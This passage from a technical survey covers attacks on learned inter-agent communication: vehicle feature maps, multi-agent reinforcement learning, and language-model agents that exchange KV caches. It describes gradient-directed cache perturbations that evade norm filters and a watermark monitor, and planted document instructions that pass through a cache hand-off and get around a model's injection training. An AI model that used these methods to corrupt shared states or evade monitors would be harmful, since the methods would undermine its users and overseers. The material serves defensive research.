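SignDeepSC did best in every column, but the comparison favours it. Adversarial training used changes of only 0.1, a seventh the size of those in the test. The signature was sent over a cleaner channel, at 20 dB, and the attacker couldn't alter it. Even so, its score of 0.278 means most of the original wording was lost.

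The side channel also becomes a single point of failure. When the designers removed the signature from the trained system, its score fell to 0.004 without any attack, and small crafted changes to the signature removed most of the protection. They suggest protecting the side channel with encryption or frequency hopping. The signature is short enough that the sender could also transmit it digitally with a MAC. These measures would not help against a crafted sentence or a dishonest sender, because the signature summarizes whatever the encoder produced, true or false.

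### Comparing several senders

Messages from other senders may expose a false message that authentication misses. In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange feature maps, grids of learned numbers that describe their surroundings, and each vehicle combines the maps it receives with its own. By 2021, researchers had shown that a malicious message almost indistinguishable from a genuine one could severely degrade systems that shared learned features. *GLST* (2026) considers several compromised vehicles that each add a small disturbance to their own maps. It treats authentication as a separate problem because these vehicles are legitimate members of the group.

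ROBOSAC, a defence covered in the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), draws random subsets of the other vehicles and compares each joint result with the receiving vehicle's own result. If one of five other vehicles is malicious, a random pair excludes it 60% of the time, so a few draws usually find an honest pair. Other defences compare the feature maps directly. LUCIA, described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), computes trust from the distances between maps and gives less weight to vehicles with low trust.

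Vehicles cooperate because they see different things, so checking a neighbour's map against the receiving vehicle's own view can favour a liar. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from the receiving vehicle, an honest map that includes the pedestrian will disagree with that view, while a false map of an empty road will agree with it. The attack in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) exploits differences between vehicles' views. It uses earlier maps to estimate where and when a false object would be hardest to expose, then keeps the object believable from one frame to the next. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops the assumption that the receiving vehicle is honest, which removes the trusted reference that ROBOSAC relies on.

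Researchers have studied the same problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn what to send and how to act on what they receive. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) presented an early defence that used one network to detect suspicious messages and another to reconstruct them. Tests with either network disabled showed that both were necessary.

The ablated message ensemble, from *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), offers a guarantee instead. The agent draws many small subsets of its messages, chooses an action from each, and follows the consensus. With *N* messages, of which *C* are false, the share of subsets of size *k* that contain no false message is

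C(*N* − *C*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If this share exceeds one half, any action that wins more than half the votes has the support of at least one entirely honest subset. With two false messages out of ten, 62% of pairs are honest, but only 47% of triples are. Smaller subsets therefore tolerate more liars but give the agent less information for each vote. The method always needs more honest messages than false ones, so it can't help a vehicle that hears from only one camera.

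*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) estimates how reliable each message is, and compares this approach with the ensemble and with adversarial training. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) makes attacks more selective, using the Jacobian to choose when to attack, which agent to mislead and what to send. Its attacks were among the most effective in simulated predator–prey games, but they lost their advantage in a large traffic simulation when the attacker acted often. An attacker's power therefore depends on the number and timing of attacks as well as the perturbation budget for each message.

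### Language models that exchange internal states

A KV (key-value) cache is the set of internal vectors a language model stores for text it has processed, so that it can continue without reprocessing it. Some experimental agents send each other these caches instead of written messages. The receiving model continues as if it had read the text itself, but people can't read the cache to check it.

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave several specialist agents different pieces of evidence. Each specialist sent a short written statement and its KV cache to a coordinator, which answered the question. On 65 questions, with the Qwen3-4B model, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time with the caches and 23.1% with the written statements alone. That difference could be due to chance, but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark the scores were 45.0% and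 24.4%. The caches also cut the estimated time per question from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds, but they took up about 279 megabytes per question, far more than the camera's 16 numbers.

Brito and Baquero then made one specialist malicious. The first column gives the results with caches. The second gives those of roughly comparable attacks on written messages:

| Attack on one specialist | Caches | Text |
|---|---|---|
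| None | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| Argues for a wrong answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| Replaces part of its cache with random numbers | 0.0% | 29.2% |
| Multiplies part of its cache by eight | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Reverses the sign of part of its cache | 35.4% | 27.7% |

Text scored higher under every attack than without one, which shows that a difference of a few questions means little in a test this small. The two drops to zero are far too large to be chance. One corrupted cache could make the evidence from all the honest specialists useless, while written messages limited the damage.

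Checking the written statements did not help. The verifier rejected 33 of the 65 specialists that argued for a wrong answer and 89 of the 188 honest ones, about half of each group. A filter that measured the size of the numbers in each cache caught every specialist that used random numbers or multiplied its cache by eight, and it rejected no honest ones. Removing the bad caches returned the coordinator's accuracy to at least its normal level.

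Brito and Baquero defeated this filter with an attacker who knew about it. The attacker kept the altered cache at its normal size and used the coordinator's gradient to choose its direction. Accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.7%, and the filter caught none of the 65 attacks. Random changes of normal size did no harm, so the damage again came from the direction. A trained detector also failed once the attacker optimized against it, and did slightly worse than dropping specialists at random. The attacker needed the coordinator's weights and a separate calculation for each question. Changes computed for other questions did much less damage.

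Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, found a direction that works on many questions. They ran a team of four agents with and without a malicious written instruction and extracted the main direction in which the caches differed. Adding this direction to the cache that one agent passed to the next cut accuracy on school maths problems from 87.0% to 43.4%, though the answers still looked valid. With random directions of the same strength, accuracy was 87.9%. In one example, the altered system assumed that a person had to eat whole servings, which the problem did not require, and answered 0 grams instead of 48.

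Wang and colleagues also built a detector that does not require knowing the attack direction. It caught 85% of the weakest attacks of this kind and raised false alarms on about 4% of clean runs. But it works by detecting unusual vector sizes, so Brito and Baquero's results suggest that an attacker could evade it by keeping the sizes normal.

### Authenticating a KV cache

Unlike DeepJSCC's symbols, a KV cache can arrive exactly as sent, so a message authentication code (MAC) can detect alterations. Brito and Baquero's MAC covers the cache, the sender's identity, the session and the written statement. It accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, although much of this test used stored records of the caches rather than their full contents. Dropping a rejected cache and continuing with the others restored accuracy to 33.8%. Brito and Baquero acknowledge that the MAC does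 not detect a malicious specialist that signs its own false cache.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) uses a watermark instead. The sending agent adds a secret pattern of small positive and negative amounts to 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector. A monitor with the secret key measures how closely the cache correlates with the pattern. Genuine caches scored 0.307 on average, and checks with wrong keys never exceeded 0.007 in the main test. The watermark also survived rounding to 8 bits, a change that would make a MAC fail.

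Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under every tampering attack, meaning that the monitor still found the watermark in the altered caches. Their rule flags a cache only if its score falls below 0.01, and even the strongest attack left an average score of 0.036, so the monitor would have accepted the altered caches as genuine. One attack cut accuracy on maths problems from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the score only to 0.302. That is within the normal range for genuine caches, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have caught it either. Beheshti and Xu identified which layers an attack had changed by comparing the altered caches with the originals, which a receiver wouldn't have. The watermark is therefore poor evidence that a cache is unaltered, though it is good evidence of who produced it.

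Watermarking can reveal a dishonest agent that discards its input. Each agent adds to the cache it receives, so earlier watermarks should still be present at the end. When an agent ignored its input and substituted invented content, the first agent's watermark was missing in at least 495 of 500 runs. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that this check would not catch an agent that keeps its input and adds false conclusions.

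### When an honest agent reads a malicious page

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a deceived sender. The main agent, Meta-SecAlign-8B, is trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. When it read the documents itself, it followed a planted instruction 0.4% of the time. When a smaller model without this training read them and passed on its cache, the main agent followed the instruction 26% to 30% of the time in the standard set-ups and 44.2% in the worst case.

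A learned "mapper" had to translate the cache because the two models store information differently, but it was not the main cause. The main agent still followed the instruction 31.9% of the time when an undefended model of the same design read the documents, which required no translation. Most of the main agent's protection therefore came from how it encoded the documents, and it lost that protection when another model encoded them. This supports hardening the encoding in every agent that reads untrusted material, not just the one that makes the decision.

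### Encoder defences tried on language-model agents

Adversarial training is the main encoder defence that researchers have adapted to exchanged caches. Baser and colleagues trained HandoffGuard, a small network at the receiver that corrects each incoming cache. They trained it to bring the main agent's reply from the corrected cache as close as possible to the reply the agent would give if it had read the text itself. Some of the training caches came from a model without its usual safety training. A stronger version also applied PGD to that model's embeddings.

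In one test, a Qwen model complied with 18.8% of harmful requests when it read them itself, and with 60.4% when it received them from a sender without safety training. HandoffGuard lowered the 60.4% rate to 23.3%, and its stronger version lowered it to 16.2%. The stronger version also reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 29.6% to zero, but mostly by refusing to answer. It refused 94% of inputs with planted instructions and 18% of clean ones.

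An attacker who knew HandoffGuard's weights could retrain the sending model to get 73% to 88% of harmful requests past the stronger version. An attacker who retrained the model the same way without access to the guard succeeded with only 9% to 12% of requests on the two pairs of models tested. Baser and colleagues conclude that operators must keep the weights secret and still authenticate the sender.

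As of December 2026, no one appears to have tested codebooks, information bottlenecks or Lipschitz limits as protection for exchanged KV caches, or certified such an exchange. Voting among subsets gives a guarantee in reinforcement learning, but it is poorly suited to specialists who each hold different evidence, because an honest specialist can look like an outlier for knowing something the others don't. With randomized smoothing, a given certified radius covers a smaller change per number as the message gets longer. A 279-megabyte message holds about 140 million 16-bit numbers, so a radius of 0.32 would cover an evenly spread change of only about 0.00003 in each. Shorter messages would make a guarantee easier, but the compact formats that Brito and Baquero tried, including learned discrete ones, did not consistently match written text.
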